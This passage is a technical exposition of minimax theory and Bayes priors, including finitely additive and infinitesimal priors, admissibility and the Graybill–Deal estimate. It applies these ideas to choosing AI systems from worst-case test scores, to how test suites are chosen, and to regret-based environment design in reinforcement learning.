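The larger-number game can also appear in problems that seem unrelated to size. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that deploys a model, receives an example on which the model is wrong, and deploys a revised one. The learner must always choose from a fixed class of models, one of which is correct. The paper assumes that the process generating the examples is *symmetric*, meaning that exchanging the deployed model and the correct one would not change the probability of any example. This holds, for instance, if examples come at random from the inputs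 on which the two models disagree.

For a finite class with Littlestone dimension $d$, Braverman and colleagues use the minimax theorem to prove that some learning rule needs an expected number of deployments at most proportional to $d$, however many models the class contains. They also show that this result can fail for infinite classes. Their example is a class of Littlestone dimension 1 in which each model outputs "yes" for exactly one positive integer.

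Suppose examples come from a distribution that gives integer $n$ the probability $2^{-n}$. If the learner deploys the model for $g$ and the correct one is the model for $c$, they disagree only on $g$ and $c$. The example is then $c$, which reveals the correct model, with probability

$$\frac{2^{-c}}{2^{-c} + 2^{-g}} = \frac{1}{1 + 2^{\,c-g}}.$$

This is at least 2/3 if $g$ is larger than $c$, but only about 0.001 if $c$ exceeds $g$ by 10. The learner is therefore better off guessing a number above $c$. Here the learning rule is the policy and the correct model is the context. Let the loss be 1 if the learner has not found the correct model within ten deployments, and 0 otherwise. For any learning rule, some $c$ is so far above its likely guesses that the rule almost certainly fails. But for any prior over $c$, a learner that starts with a large enough number almost certainly succeeds.

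If the class contains only the models for 1 to $N$, the learner can start with $N$ and move down by 1 after each uninformative example. This takes at most 2.5 deployments on average, whatever $N$ is. If the class has no largest number, this strategy has no starting point. Imposing a limit makes the class finite, and every limit high enough to include the correct model gives the same guarantee, but the limit also determines which model the learner deploys first.

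## Wider kinds of prior that restore the equivalence

In the larger-number game, no ordinary prior can put all its weight above every number the chooser might name, but two wider kinds of prior can. One kind drops countable additivity, and the other allows infinitesimal probabilities, which are positive but smaller than every ordinary positive number. Both lead to much more general versions of the finite theorems. But with either kind, who wins the larger-number game depends on which player may use the new probabilities.

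### Finitely additive priors

A *finitely additive* prior gives the set of all contexts a weight of 1, and the weight of two non-overlapping sets combined is the sum of their separate weights. With an ordinary prior, weights must also add up this way over infinite sequences of non-overlapping sets, so it cannot make every positive integer equally likely. A finitely additive prior can, by giving every finite set of integers a weight of 0. For any $n$, the integers above $n$ then have a total weight of 1.

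One way to try to build such a prior is to take the fraction of the first $N$ integers that belong to a set and let $N$ grow. For the even numbers, this fraction approaches 1/2. But for numbers that begin with the digit 1, it keeps swinging between about 1/9 and 5/9, so it has no limit. A prior that covers every set must assign probabilities consistently in all such cases. Mathematicians can prove that such priors exist, but the proofs do not give an explicit example.

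According to Duanmu and colleagues, David Heath and William Sudderth proved in 1972 that the minimax equality holds with these priors if every policy's risk is bounded and the chooser can mix policies. A least favorable prior exists, and every minimax policy is Bayes for it. This follows from the theorem for finitely many policies. If $V$ is the minimax risk, then for any finite list of policies, some ordinary prior gives every policy on the list an average risk of at least $V$, or as close to $V$ as one likes. Longer lists may require different priors, and these may have no ordinary limit. But the finitely additive priors always form a compact set, so one of them gives every policy an average risk of at least $V$.

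### Finitely additive mixtures

The chooser's mixtures can be finitely additive too. In the example where policy $n$ has a loss of $1 + 1/n$ in both contexts, no ordinary mixture is minimax. A finitely additive mixture that gives every finite set of policies zero probability has a loss of exactly 1, which ordinary mixtures can approach but not reach.

Schervish, Seidenfeld and colleagues (2019), in *What finite-additivity can add to decision theory*, allow both finitely additive priors and finitely additive mixtures. They assume only that the loss is bounded below, so it can be infinite. In every such problem, the admissible policies form a complete class, and each is Bayes for some prior. A minimax policy and a least favorable prior also exist, and every minimax policy is Bayes for that prior. If a policy with bounded risk is not Bayes for any prior, another policy beats it by a fixed margin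 in every context, whether or not the set of contexts is compact.

A prior may still have no Bayes policy. In an example from Schervish and colleagues, the context is a number strictly between 0 and 1, and the chooser picks an interval. The loss is 0.1 times the length left uncovered, plus 1 divided by the interval's length if the interval contains the context. Suppose the prior gives a weight of 1 to every interval from 0 to $b$, however small $b$ is. The interval from $1/n$ to 1 has an average loss of $0.1/n$, which approaches 0 as $n$ grows. No policy has an average loss of 0, because a mixture that leaves almost no length uncovered has a high probability of covering any given context.

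Allowing finitely additive mixtures also changes which policies are admissible. In the problem with infinitely many radio channels, one of which is jammed, every ordinary mixture was admissible. A finitely additive mixture that gives each channel zero probability has zero risk in every context, so it dominates every ordinary mixture. If only the priors are finitely additive, the ordinary mixtures remain admissible. They also become Bayes, because each has an average loss of 0 under a prior that makes all channels equally likely to be jammed.

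### Who wins the larger-number game

In the larger-number game, the chooser names $n$ and loses 1 if the context $m$ is larger. Let $U$ be a finitely additive distribution over the positive integers that gives every finite set weight 0.

If only nature may use $U$, the context exceeds with probability 1 any number the chooser names. Every ordinary mixture also has an average loss of 1, so the right side of the minimax equality rises from 0 to 1 and nature wins. If only the chooser may use $U$, then in every context $m$ the number named is at least $m$ with probability 1. The left side then falls from 1 to 0, and the chooser wins.

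If both use $U$, the answer depends on which average one takes first. Write $\mathbf{1}[n<m]$ for the loss. Then

$$\int\!\Big(\int \mathbf{1}[n<m]\,dU(n)\Big)dU(m) = 0, \qquad \int\!\Big(\int \mathbf{1}[n<m]\,dU(m)\Big)dU(n) = 1.$$

With ordinary probabilities, the two orders would agree. Schervish and colleagues average over the chooser's mixture first and over contexts last, because this order is closest to the usual definition of risk, and under this convention the chooser wins. They acknowledge that observations, actions and contexts allow six orders, and that a Bayesian might want a different one.

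The equality in this game therefore depends on who may use $U$ and on the order of averaging, neither of which the original game specifies. In the buffer problem, letting nature use $U$ has the same effect as adding a site with unlimited bursts, and letting the chooser use it has the same effect as adding a buffer that never overflows.

Extending only the priors is easier to defend, because it leaves the available policies and their risks unchanged. A merely finitely additive mixture of policies would require randomization that no machine can perform, because if a program draws a number by flipping coins and is certain to stop, the probabilities of its possible outputs add up to 1. A prior, by contrast, need only describe an opinion, and Savage's theory of personal probability requires only that such opinions be finitely additive. However, Liu (2019) argues in *Countable additivity, idealization,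 and conceptual realism* that Savage's reason for not requiring countable additivity is inconclusive.

Even when only the priors change, a Bayes policy can be a poor choice. For estimating normal means, a finitely additive limit of normal priors with growing variance gives every bounded region zero weight, and reporting the readings is Bayes for this limit. With three or more means, the James–Stein policy has lower risk in every context, yet both policies are Bayes. The James–Stein policy's advantage shrinks to zero as the true values grow, so the contexts where the advantage exceeds any fixed positive amount have zero weight, and the two policies have the same average risk under this prior.

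### Infinitesimal weights

An infinitesimal weight can break ties of this kind. When context A is certain, P has losses (0, 8) and ties with the dominated policy, which has losses (0, 9). Suppose instead that B has probability $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is positive but smaller than 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and every other ordinary positive number. The average losses are then $8\varepsilon$ and $9\varepsilon$, so P is better. But $\varepsilon$ is too small for any ordinary difference in B to outweigh an ordinary difference in A.

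*Nonstandard analysis*, which Abraham Robinson developed from ideas in mathematical logic, makes this arithmetic rigorous. It adds infinitesimal and infinite numbers to the real numbers and extends every set and function to match. Under a *transfer principle*, any statement of elementary (first-order) logic that is true of the original objects is also true of the extended ones. For example, an infinite integer $K$ has a successor $K+1$, and a prior can give each integer from 1 to $K$ a weight of $1/K$. These integers include every ordinary positive integer, but one can add up their weights as if there were finitely many. Every finite number in the extended system is infinitely close to exactly one real number, called its *standard part*.

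With these priors, Duanmu and colleagues prove a minimax theorem for arbitrary statistical decision problems in which the chooser can mix policies and losses are never negative:

$$\inf_\delta \sup_\theta r(\theta,\delta) = \max_\Pi \inf_\delta \operatorname{st}\big(r(\Pi,\delta)\big).$$

Here $\Pi$ ranges over nonstandard priors, $\delta$ ranges over ordinary policies, and "st" means the standard part. If the minimax risk is finite, every minimax policy has an average risk under the worst such prior that is within an infinitesimal of the lowest.

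The theorem also covers infinite risks. In one example, the context $\theta$ and the action $a$ are real numbers. The loss is $|\theta - a|$ if this distance is a rational number, and 0 otherwise. The chooser may mix at most countably many actions. Every such mixture has infinite worst-case risk, because it gives some action positive probability, and the context can be an arbitrarily large rational distance from that action. But for any ordinary prior, some action is at an irrational distance from the context with probability 1, so its average loss is 0. A suitable nonstandard prior makes the average loss of every available policy infinite, matching the worst-case risk.

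In the larger-number game, nature can put all its weight on one infinite integer $K$, and every ordinary policy then loses with probability infinitely close to 1. If we take the standard part of the weight this prior gives to each set of contexts, we get a finitely additive prior that gives every finite set zero weight. Duanmu and colleagues derive Heath and Sudderth's theorem from their own in the same way.

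The theorem extends nature's options but not the chooser's. If the chooser could also name infinite integers, $K$ would no longer exceed every integer the chooser could name. By the transfer principle, the extended game would then have the same gap between the two values as the original.

### Admissibility without regularity conditions

Under the finite theorem, when there are finitely many pure policies, a policy is admissible exactly when it is Bayes for some prior with full support. *Admissibility is Bayes optimality with infinitesimals* (Duanmu, Roy and Schrittesser, 2021) proves a version for any number of policies and contexts. If the chooser can mix policies, a policy is admissible exactly when it is Bayes among ordinary policies for a nonstandard prior that gives every ordinary context positive, possibly infinitesimal, weight. The result requires losses bounded below and finite risks,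 but not compactness or continuity.

Such a Bayes policy is admissible for the same reason as in the finite case. The proof of the converse first compares an admissible policy with the mixtures of finitely many others. Finitely many contexts are enough to show that none of these mixtures dominates it, so the finite theorem gives a prior with full support on those contexts. Nonstandard analysis provides lists that include every ordinary policy and context but still behave like finite lists. Applying the finite theorem to these lists gives the required prior.

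The guessing problem with squared error shows why the comparison covers only ordinary policies. The choice $a = 0$ is admissible but is not Bayes for any ordinary prior with full support. If context B has infinitesimal probability $\varepsilon$, choosing 0 has an average loss of $\varepsilon$, while any other ordinary choice has a non-infinitesimal average loss. The choice $a = \varepsilon$, which is not ordinary, would do slightly better than 0, with an average loss of $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)$.

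The same theorem covers the earlier example where doing nothing is admissible but not Bayes. Each alternative policy $k$ has a loss of 1 in contexts strictly between 0 and $1/k$. An infinitesimal context lies inside all these intervals, so a prior that puts almost all its weight on that context makes doing nothing best.

### An application to combining two instruments

Blyth's method uses a sequence of priors to prove that a policy is admissible. Duanmu and colleagues show that a nonstandard version with a single prior can, in principle, prove the admissibility of every admissible policy. They apply it to a well-known estimate whose admissibility among all estimates was still open.

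Two instruments each take $n$ readings of the same quantity, with normal errors whose variances $\sigma_1^2$ and $\sigma_2^2$ are unknown. The *Graybill–Deal estimate* weights each instrument's average by the inverse of its sample variance. With sample variances of 1 and 4, for example, it gives the first average a weight of 4/5 and the second 1/5. Duanmu and colleagues compare it with other unbiased estimates that give the second average a weight $\phi$ between 0 and 1, depending only on the sample variances $S_1^2$ and $S_2^2$. Under squared error the risk is

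$$\frac{\sigma_1^2\sigma_2^2}{n(\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2)} + \frac{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}{n}\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\Big(\phi - \frac{\sigma_1^2}{\sigma_1^2+\sigma_2^2}\Big)^2\Big].$$

Every estimate in the class has the same first term, so the problem reduces to estimating the first instrument's share of the total variance. The Graybill–Deal estimate uses $S_1^2/(S_1^2+S_2^2)$ for this share.

For each variance, they choose an inverse gamma prior, a standard family for unknown variances, with shape $\alpha$ below 1/2 and infinitesimal scale $\beta$. The Bayes weight is then

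$$\phi = \frac{S_1^2 + 2\beta/(n-1)}{S_1^2 + S_2^2 + 4\beta/(n-1)}.$$

Using the Graybill–Deal weight instead raises the average risk by at most a constant times $\beta$. By Blyth's argument, no estimate in the class can dominate the Graybill–Deal estimate if the prior gives every small region of variances infinitely more weight than this increase. It does, because each region's prior weight is at least a constant times $\beta^{2\alpha}$, which is infinitely larger than $\beta$ when $2\alpha < 1$, as it is here.

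The result is stated for two or more readings per instrument, but the proof uses posterior means of the variances, which are finite only with three or more readings. The proof also works if $\beta$ is a sequence of real numbers tending to zero, so infinitesimals shorten it but are not necessary.

### Updating and acting on such priors

Suppose bursts at a site with limit $m$ are equally likely to have any size from 1 to $m$, and the engineer observes a burst of 10. This has probability $1/m$ if $m$ is at least 10. Under the finitely additive prior $U$, the average of $1/m$ is 0, so Bayes' rule requires dividing 0 by 0.

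A nonstandard prior that spreads its weight evenly from 1 to an infinite $K$ avoids this division. After one burst, however, almost all the weight is still on infinite limits, because the sum of $1/m$ grows without bound. If a second burst has size 4, the weights become proportional to $1/m^2$, whose sum is finite, and the probability that the limit exceeds 100 is about 9 percent. An improper prior with equal weights gives the same answer without infinitesimals.

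Someone with a finitely additive prior can instead specify the updated probabilities separately. Heath and Sudderth (1978), in *On Finitely Additive Priors, Coherence, and Extended Admissibility*, calculate them for a class of problems that includes estimating an unknown shift, such as a normal mean. But probabilities that seem reasonable after each possible observation may be inconsistent with one another. Suppose someone assigns $U$ to each of two unknown integers, whatever the value of the other. On learning either integer, this person would be certain that the other is larger. Duanmu and Roy describe such failures, known as *nonconglomerability*, as a drawback of abandoning the standard Bayesian framework.

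Being unable to write a prior down explicitly is often a smaller problem than the fact that the prior may not help the chooser decide. To compare policies in the larger-number game, we only need to know that $U$ gives every finite set zero weight, not what weight it gives to numbers that begin with 1. But $U$ doesn't help us choose a buffer size, because every buffer overflows with probability 1 under $U$, so every size is Bayes. An infinitesimal prior can break ties, but it also implies extreme preferences. If B has infinitesimal probability, policy P, with losses (0, 8), is better than a policy with losses (0.001, 0), and this would still be true if P's loss in B were 8 million.

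Defenders can reply that these priors stand for sequences of ordinary ones. Duanmu and colleagues prove this for the minimax theorem under two conditions. First, the set of contexts must be *totally bounded*, meaning that for any positive distance, some finite set of contexts includes one within that distance of every context. Second, a single limit must apply to how fast every policy's risk changes with the context. The ordinary minimax equality then holds, and some sequence of priors on finitely many contexts has best-response risks that converge to the minimax risk.

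The ordinary equality can fail when either condition is missing, as in these two games. In Ferguson's version of the game, the contexts 1, 1/2, 1/3, … are totally bounded, but losses jump too sharply between neighboring contexts. In the second game, contexts and actions are whole numbers, and the loss rises gradually from −1 to 1 as the context increases past the action. These losses are smooth enough, but the contexts are not totally bounded. In both games, no sequence of ordinary priors can bring the Bayes risk up to the minimax risk, even in the limit.

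When the shortlist is finite, an ordinary prior can justify choosing an admissible policy even in irregular problems. The proof of the admissibility theorem shows that some prior on finitely many contexts makes that policy at least as good on average as everything on the list. Similarly, for any finite list of buffers, an ordinary prior that puts all its weight on a burst larger than any of them can hold makes them all overflow, though no single ordinary prior does this for every list.

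## What a worst-case choice from test scores implies

Someone who compares finished AI systems by their test scores has a short list of systems and a short list of contexts. Ordinary priors are enough in this case, and a small calculation shows whether the system with the highest worst-case score is also the best choice under some prior. The choice of tests strongly affects the answer, because leaving out a context gives it a weight of zero.

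### Searching for weights

Suppose an evaluator tests four systems in three contexts and records the percentage of errors:

| System | Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | Worst | Equal-weight average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S1 | 2 | 12 | 6 | 12 | 6.67 |
| S2 | 10 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 6.00 |
| S3 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8 | 8.00 |
| S4 | 4 | 6 | 15 | 15 | 8.33 |

The evaluator can release only one system and picks S3, whose error rate never exceeds 8 percent. Let $e_{jk}$ be the error rate of system $j$ in context $k$, and let $s$ be the pick. The following *linear program*, a type of problem that standard software solves exactly, looks for weights $\pi_k$ that favor the pick by the largest possible margin $t$:

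$$\text{maximize } t \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_k \pi_k\,(e_{jk} - e_{sk}) \ge t \ \text{ for every } j \ne s, \qquad \sum_k \pi_k = 1, \quad \pi_k \ge 0.$$

If the largest margin $t^*$ is zero or more, the weights are a prior under which no other system has a lower average error; otherwise, no such prior exists. For S3, $t^*$ is −1.50, so under any weights some other system has an average error at least 1.50 points lower.

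For given weights, the best margin is the smallest average difference between a rival and the pick. The finite minimax equality, applied to the table of differences, therefore gives

$$t^* = \max_\pi \min_{j \ne s} \sum_k \pi_k (e_{jk} - e_{sk}) = \min_w \max_k \sum_{j \ne s} w_j (e_{jk} - e_{sk}),$$

where $w$ ranges over mixtures of the other systems. The right side is negative exactly when some mixture has fewer errors than the pick in every context, which is the earlier test for a pure policy that is Bayes for no prior.

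One such mixture uses S1 and S2 with equal probability and has error rates of 6, 7.5 and 5.5. The best mixture uses S1, S2 and S4 with probabilities of about 0.35, 0.53 and 0.12, and has an error rate of 6.50 in every context. An evaluator who cannot mix systems may still prefer S3, for the same reason that a chooser may prefer R to P and Q.

*Decision making under uncertainty using imprecise probabilities* (Troffaes, 2018) gives a similar example with bets on a coin. The bet chosen by the worst-case rule pays 2.35 on either result, but a mixture of two other bets has an expected payoff of 2.40 either way.

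Researchers who work with sets of priors call an option *E-admissible* if some prior in the set makes it best. Troffaes credits two groups with independently developing, in 2005, a practical way to find these options by linear programming. *Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) describes a version that gives each rival option its own shortfall and minimizes their sum, which reaches zero exactly when some prior in the set makes the chosen option best. The version with a single margin also measures how far the chosen option is from gaining or losing such a prior.

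### The weights that support a pick

Now suppose that S3 has error rates of 5, 7 and 7. It is again the worst-case pick, but this time it also has the lowest average error under some priors. With weights of 0.475, 0.4 and 0.125, S3 averages 6.05, compared with 6.5 for S1, 6.575 for S2 and 6.175 for S4. Its largest lead over the next best is 0.41, at weights of about 0.455, 0.387 and 0.157.

S3 is at least as good as each rival under these conditions:

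- Against S1: $3\pi_1 + \pi_3 \le 5\pi_2$.
- Against S2: $4\pi_2 + 2\pi_3 \le 5\pi_1$.
- Against S4: $\pi_1 + \pi_2 \le 8\pi_3$, so context 3 needs a weight of at least 1/9.

The weights that meet all three conditions form a triangle, with these corners:

| Context 1 | Context 2 | Context 3 | S3 ties with |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.368 | 0.289 | 0.342 | S1 and S2 |
| 0.542 | 0.347 | 0.111 | S1 and S4 |
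| 0.420 | 0.469 | 0.111 | S2 and S4 |

This triangle covers about 3 percent of all possible weightings. Equal weights lie outside it, and under them S2 is the best choice, with an average of 6.00 against 6.33 for S3. The weights can also be read as proportions of tests. If the evaluator had run three tests like context 1, three like context 2 and one like context 3, S3 would have had the lowest plain average.

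An evaluator who knows something about future use can add that knowledge to the program as a constraint. For example, if context 3 will make up at least 35 percent of use, no suitable prior remains, because every prior in the triangle gives that context at most 34.2 percent of the weight.

S3 has a supporting prior, but a mixture of the three systems has a better worst-case guarantee. Choosing S1, S2 and S3 at random with probabilities 2/19, 6/19 and 11/19 gives an error rate of 6.26 in every context, while S3's worst rate is 7. The first corner of the triangle is the least favorable prior for the table, and under it all three systems and the mixture have the same expected error rate. S3 still has a supporting prior because it makes fewer errors than the mixture in context 1.

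The philosopher Isaac Levi combined the two standards in a different order. According to *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* (2013), his rule first keeps only the E-admissible options and then picks the one with the best worst case. In the original table, where S3 has an error rate of 8 percent everywhere, this rule rejects S3 and picks S2. Some prior supports S2, but the highest possible error rate rises from 8 to 10 percent.

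### What the test suite decides

Choosing which contexts to test can affect a worst-case evaluator's decision much as weighting the contexts would, even if the evaluator assigns no explicit weights. Suppose the evaluator leaves context 3 out of the table with the new scores for S3. S4 then has the lowest worst-case error rate, 6 percent against 7 percent for S3, and also beats S3 in both remaining contexts. The evaluator would release S4, which has an error rate of 15 percent in the untested context 3.

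Duplicating a test changes averages but not worst cases, as happened when the table for P, Q and R listed context A twice. If the suite includes context 1 twice, S1 replaces S2 as the system with the lowest average, while S3 remains the worst-case choice.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* recounts a theorem by Kenneth Arrow and Leonid Hurwicz about choosing without probabilities. They required a rule to ignore labels and duplicated contexts, to respect dominance, and to make consistent choices when options are added or removed. Under some regularity conditions, such a rule can use only the best and worst result of each option, so making it ignore duplicates also means ignoring every result in between.

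In *Re-evaluating Evaluation*, Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues (2018) propose *Nash averaging*, a way to handle duplicates that still uses averages. It treats evaluation as a game in which one player picks a system and the other picks a task. Each system's rating is its average score under the second player's equilibrium mixture of tasks, which is a least favorable prior. With the new table's unadjusted error rates, S1, S2 and S3 tie at 6.26 and S4 gets 8.34. Adding a second copy of context 1 would split that context's weight between the two copies and leave these ratings unchanged.

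*Deviation Ratings* (2025) presents this property as an advantage because evaluators can include all available tests without curating them. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) objects that a few tasks may then determine the ratings even when there is plenty of data, and that evaluators lose one way to give important tasks more weight. The objection is strongest when a suite contains many similar tests because users often perform the task being tested. The number of similar tests then reflects how common the task is, and removing the effect of the copies discards that information.

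Pooling contexts can matter as much as duplicating them. If the evaluator reports contexts 1 and 2 as a single average, the error rates in the two remaining columns are (7, 6) for S1, (6.5, 5) for S2, (6, 7) for S3 and (5, 15) for S4. S2 becomes the worst-case choice because the average hides its 10 percent error rate in context 1. S2 also dominates S1, which had the lowest error rate in context 1 before pooling. *Decision Making with Linear Constraints on Probabilities* notes more generally that merging states can change which actions are E-admissible.

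A single very hard context, like the site with unavoidable damage, can decide the worst-case choice. Suppose the evaluator adds a fourth context in which S1 to S4 have error rates of 40, 41, 42 and 39 percent. S4 becomes the worst-case choice because its error rate there is one point lower than S1's, and its 15 percent error rate in context 3 no longer affects the choice. Minimizing the worst regret returns the choice to S3, whose worst regret is 4, compared with 9 for S1, 8 for S2 and 10 for S4.

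### Noise in the highest score

Several recent evaluations report results for the worst context alongside the average. *Where Detectors Fail* (2026) compares fake-news detectors across subject areas. Two of them average 91.58 and 91.63 percent accuracy, but score 86.96 and 89.66 percent in their weakest areas. A third averages 88.65 percent, but scores 97.37 percent on military news and 75 percent on science.

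*CIFA* (2026) does the same for face analysis, with subgroups that combine personal characteristics with the conditions of the photograph. It finds gaps large enough to be good reason to look beyond the average. In the most extreme case, the ResNet-50 network is right 92.34 percent of the time overall but only 65.91 percent in its worst subgroup.

Smaller gaps are harder to interpret, because chance tends to raise the highest of many measured error rates. Suppose a system's true error rate is 8 percent in each of 24 contexts and the evaluator runs 200 independent tests in each. The highest measured rate will average about 12 percent. With 2,000 tests per context, it will still average about 9.2 percent.

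This bias favors some systems over others. Suppose one system has true error rates of 8, 8 and 8 percent and another has 2, 2 and 8 percent, with a measurement error of about 2 points in each score. Both have a true worst case of 8 percent, but the first has three chances to get an unluckily high score, so the second will look better about three times out of four. For the same reason, duplicating a context leaves the measured worst case unchanged only if the scores are exact copies, because testing the context again creates another chance of a high score.

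*CIFA* reports worst-subgroup accuracies of 71.74 percent for the network ResNet-50 and 71.43 percent for the network ViT-B/16 on one set of photographs, although ViT-B/16 has the higher overall accuracy. If the networks' errors were independent, an evaluator would need more than 150,000 photographs per subgroup to distinguish this 0.31-point difference from chance with the usual confidence. It would be unwise to choose between the networks based on this difference.

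The highest loss over a set of groups can never be below the mean loss, and chance alone makes it higher. The size of the gap is therefore informative only when compared with the gap that noise would produce. *Equitable System-Prompt Selection via Constrained Mixed-Strategy GroupDRO* (2026) reports this gap over 24 groups and treats its always being positive as a reason to optimize for the worst group. The paper's regression analysis addresses more directly whether the groups differ.

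Choosing among systems adds a bias in the other direction, because the lowest measured worst-case error rate is probably low partly by luck. An evaluator can reduce both biases by using one set of tests to choose the system and find its worst context, and a fresh set to measure the error rate there. This gives an unbiased estimate for that context, though the system's true error rate may be higher in another.

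The margin from the linear program shows how much measurement error the implied prior can tolerate. With the new scores for S3, the margin is 0.41. An error of a given size in every score can change the difference between two systems by at most twice that size, so if all scores are within 0.2 points of the truth, some prior still supports S3. With 200 tests per context, errors are usually much larger than 0.2 points.

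### Which contexts belong in the table

Recent work on AI evaluation pays more attention to choosing contexts than to weighting them. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) examines the European Union's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to have an appropriate level of robustness but sets no metrics or thresholds. An existing technical standard describes robustness as maintaining performance under any circumstances. This is a worst-case requirement without a list of cases, so nobody can check whether a system meets it.

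Tamponi and colleagues ask what performance must remain stable and what changes the system must withstand. In the table, the answer to the first question determines what the numbers measure, and the answer to the second determines the columns. They consider resistance to deliberate attacks crucial for self-driving cars but not necessarily relevant for an epidemiologist forecasting the spread of a virus. They propose general standards for shared terms, separate standards for each sector's risks, and a repository of tests that providers can update.

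*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026) argues that the conditions of use are part of what an evaluation claims. A company that has tested an automated car only on certain roads and in certain weather needs more evidence before claiming that the car performs well elsewhere. This principle limits the conclusion to the tested columns but does not determine which columns to add. Listing every relevant column is often impossible, as *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (2025) points out for subgroups of people. Ten yes-or-no characteristics already produce 1,024 combinations.

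Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026), in *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, suggest starting with the people who will use the system, be responsible for it or be affected by it. From interviews, documents and records of existing work, the evaluator writes a "Context Brief" that covers likely uses, constraints, uncertainties and the outcomes to measure. Their example is a rail company that wants to use AI to rank job applicants across 20 regions. Managers might care more about whether staff rely too much on the ranking than about its accuracy. The brief could therefore change both the list of contexts and what counts as an error.

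*HALF* (2025) goes further by stating its weights openly. It combines fairness scores from several areas of use into a single number, giving more weight to areas where bias does more harm. It also finds that models with little bias in one area often show severe bias in another, so evaluators cannot safely infer scores for an untested area from scores in the others.

Such weights combine how often a context occurs with how much harm an error does there, and the linear program's output is not enough to separate the two. If an error in context 3 does five times as much harm as one elsewhere, the weights 0.475, 0.4 and 0.125 correspond to probabilities of about 0.53, 0.44 and 0.03. The worst-case pick may also change if the evaluator compares harm instead of error rates.

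*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) breaks expected harm into the probability of a failure, the probability that the failure leads to harm despite safeguards, and the severity of that harm. Suppose human reviewers stop two of every three errors in context 3 before they cause harm. S4's figure there falls from 15 to 5, its worst figure becomes 6, and it replaces S3 as the worst-case choice. On this view, each row of the table should describe a complete system, including its tools, permissions and safeguards, and the row can become out of date when any of these changes. Srivastava says nobody has yet validated the framework empirically.

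### Another meaning of "admissible"

*Admissibility Alignment* (Duffey, 2026) also evaluates policies across many possible conditions, but uses "admissible" in a different sense. There, a policy is admissible if its probability of breaking a constraint and its average loss in the worst fraction of simulated outcomes both stay below limits that an institution sets. Statistical admissibility depends only on how a policy compares with other policies.

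Duffey's example shows that the two senses can give different results. An aggressive policy and a cautious one each act for 20 steps, with a 2 percent chance at each step that conditions turn permanently bad. The aggressive policy earns 1.2 per step in normal conditions and the cautious one earns 1.0. Both lose 2 per step in bad conditions, and the aggressive policy loses an extra 10 when they begin. Their average totals are almost equal, at 8.75 and 8.87, but the aggressive policy totals −40 or worse in 7.8 percent of simulations, compared with 2.0 percent for the cautious one. Duffey therefore classifies the aggressive policy as inadmissible.

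Whether the aggressive policy is admissible in the statistical sense depends on what counts as a context. If the contexts are the possible times at which conditions turn bad, including never, the aggressive policy earns 24 instead of 20 when they never do. Neither policy dominates the other, so both are admissible. If the 2 percent chance is known and belongs to a single context, only the averages matter, and the aggressive policy is inadmissible because its average is slightly lower. Neither comparison uses Duffey's limits, and a policy can satisfy both limits even if another policy does better in every context.

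## Policies trained for unknown environments

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy by letting it act in an environment and adjusting it to earn more reward. A simulator can supply many environments, so the trainer must decide how often to use each one. The standard method, *domain randomization*, draws training environments from a fixed distribution. In *regret-based environment design*, an adversary keeps changing the distribution to favor environments where the current policy has high regret.

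### A fixed prior and a moving one

As before, each environment is a context $\theta$. Let $V(\theta,\delta)$ be the expected total reward, or *return*, of policy $\delta$ in $\theta$. The policy's regret $g(\theta,\delta)$ is the best return available in $\theta$ minus $V(\theta,\delta)$.

Domain randomization with distribution $\pi$ looks for the policy with the highest $\sum_\theta \pi(\theta)V(\theta,\delta)$, which is the Bayes policy for the prior $\pi$. Environment design aims at

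$$\min_\delta \max_\pi \sum_\theta \pi(\theta)\,g(\theta,\delta).$$

Choosing a policy to minimize expected regret under the worst distribution over environments is the minimax-regret standard, because for any fixed policy that distribution can put all its weight on a single environment. The adversary that chooses the distribution has the same role as the changing group weights in distributionally robust optimization.

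Kleine Buening and colleagues proved the minimax equality for problems with finitely many environments, states and actions, a known reward function and a fixed number of steps. Such problems have finitely many possible histories and therefore finitely many pure policies, so the finite theorem applies to both return and regret.

They prefer regret because an adversary that minimizes return can choose an environment that gives no reward whatever the policy does. Every policy then has a worst-case return of zero, so all policies tie under the minimax standard. Regret in that environment is also zero, so an adversary that maximizes regret has no reason to choose it.

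The equality also depends on the benchmark for regret. Suppose a robot can open only one of two doors. The prize is behind door 1 in the first environment and behind door 2 in the second, and the robot doesn't know which environment it is in. Choosing a door at random with equal probability has a regret of 1/2 in both environments, and no policy can guarantee less. If the environments are equally likely, every policy has an average regret of 1/2, so the equality holds.

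Now suppose the benchmark is the best policy for someone who knows the prior but not the environment. The best reply to any prior then has zero regret by definition, so the right side of the equality is 0. The left side is still 1/2, because a prior can make either environment certain. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that the equality fails in this way whenever two environments share no optimal policy.

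With the usual benchmark, always opening door 1 is a best reply to the worst prior, but its worst-case regret is 1, and only the even mixture is minimax. As with P and Q, training a policy against the worst prior can therefore produce a best reply that is not minimax. The example also supports a conjecture by Kleine Buening and colleagues that the equality generally fails when policies must be deterministic. Without mixing, the lowest worst-case regret is 1, but the lowest average regret under the worst prior is still only 1/2.

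### Finding worst priors

For finitely many environments, Kleine Buening and colleagues search for the worst prior by repeatedly discarding candidates. In each round, they take a prior near the center of the remaining candidates, compute its Bayes policy, and discard every prior under which this policy has lower average regret than under the central one. A discarded prior cannot be the worst, because its own Bayes policy has average regret at least as low. With high probability, each round removes at least a third of the remaining candidates by volume, so 20 rounds leave at most about 0.03 percent of the original volume.

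In an example with two random environments and five steps, the minimax policy again mixes two pure best replies to the worst prior.

They also plot *posterior sampling*, which draws an environment from the current prior and acts as if it were the true one. In the door problem, if the first environment has probability $p$, posterior sampling has average regret $2p(1-p)$, while the Bayes policy has average regret equal to the smaller of $p$ and $1-p$. At $p=0.9$ these regrets are 0.18 and 0.10, and at the worst prior, $p=1/2$, both are 1/2.

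A larger experiment compared the minimax policy with the best reply to a uniform prior in each of five sets of 16 random environments. By definition, the minimax policy cannot have higher worst-case regret, so the useful finding is that its worst-case regret was much lower.

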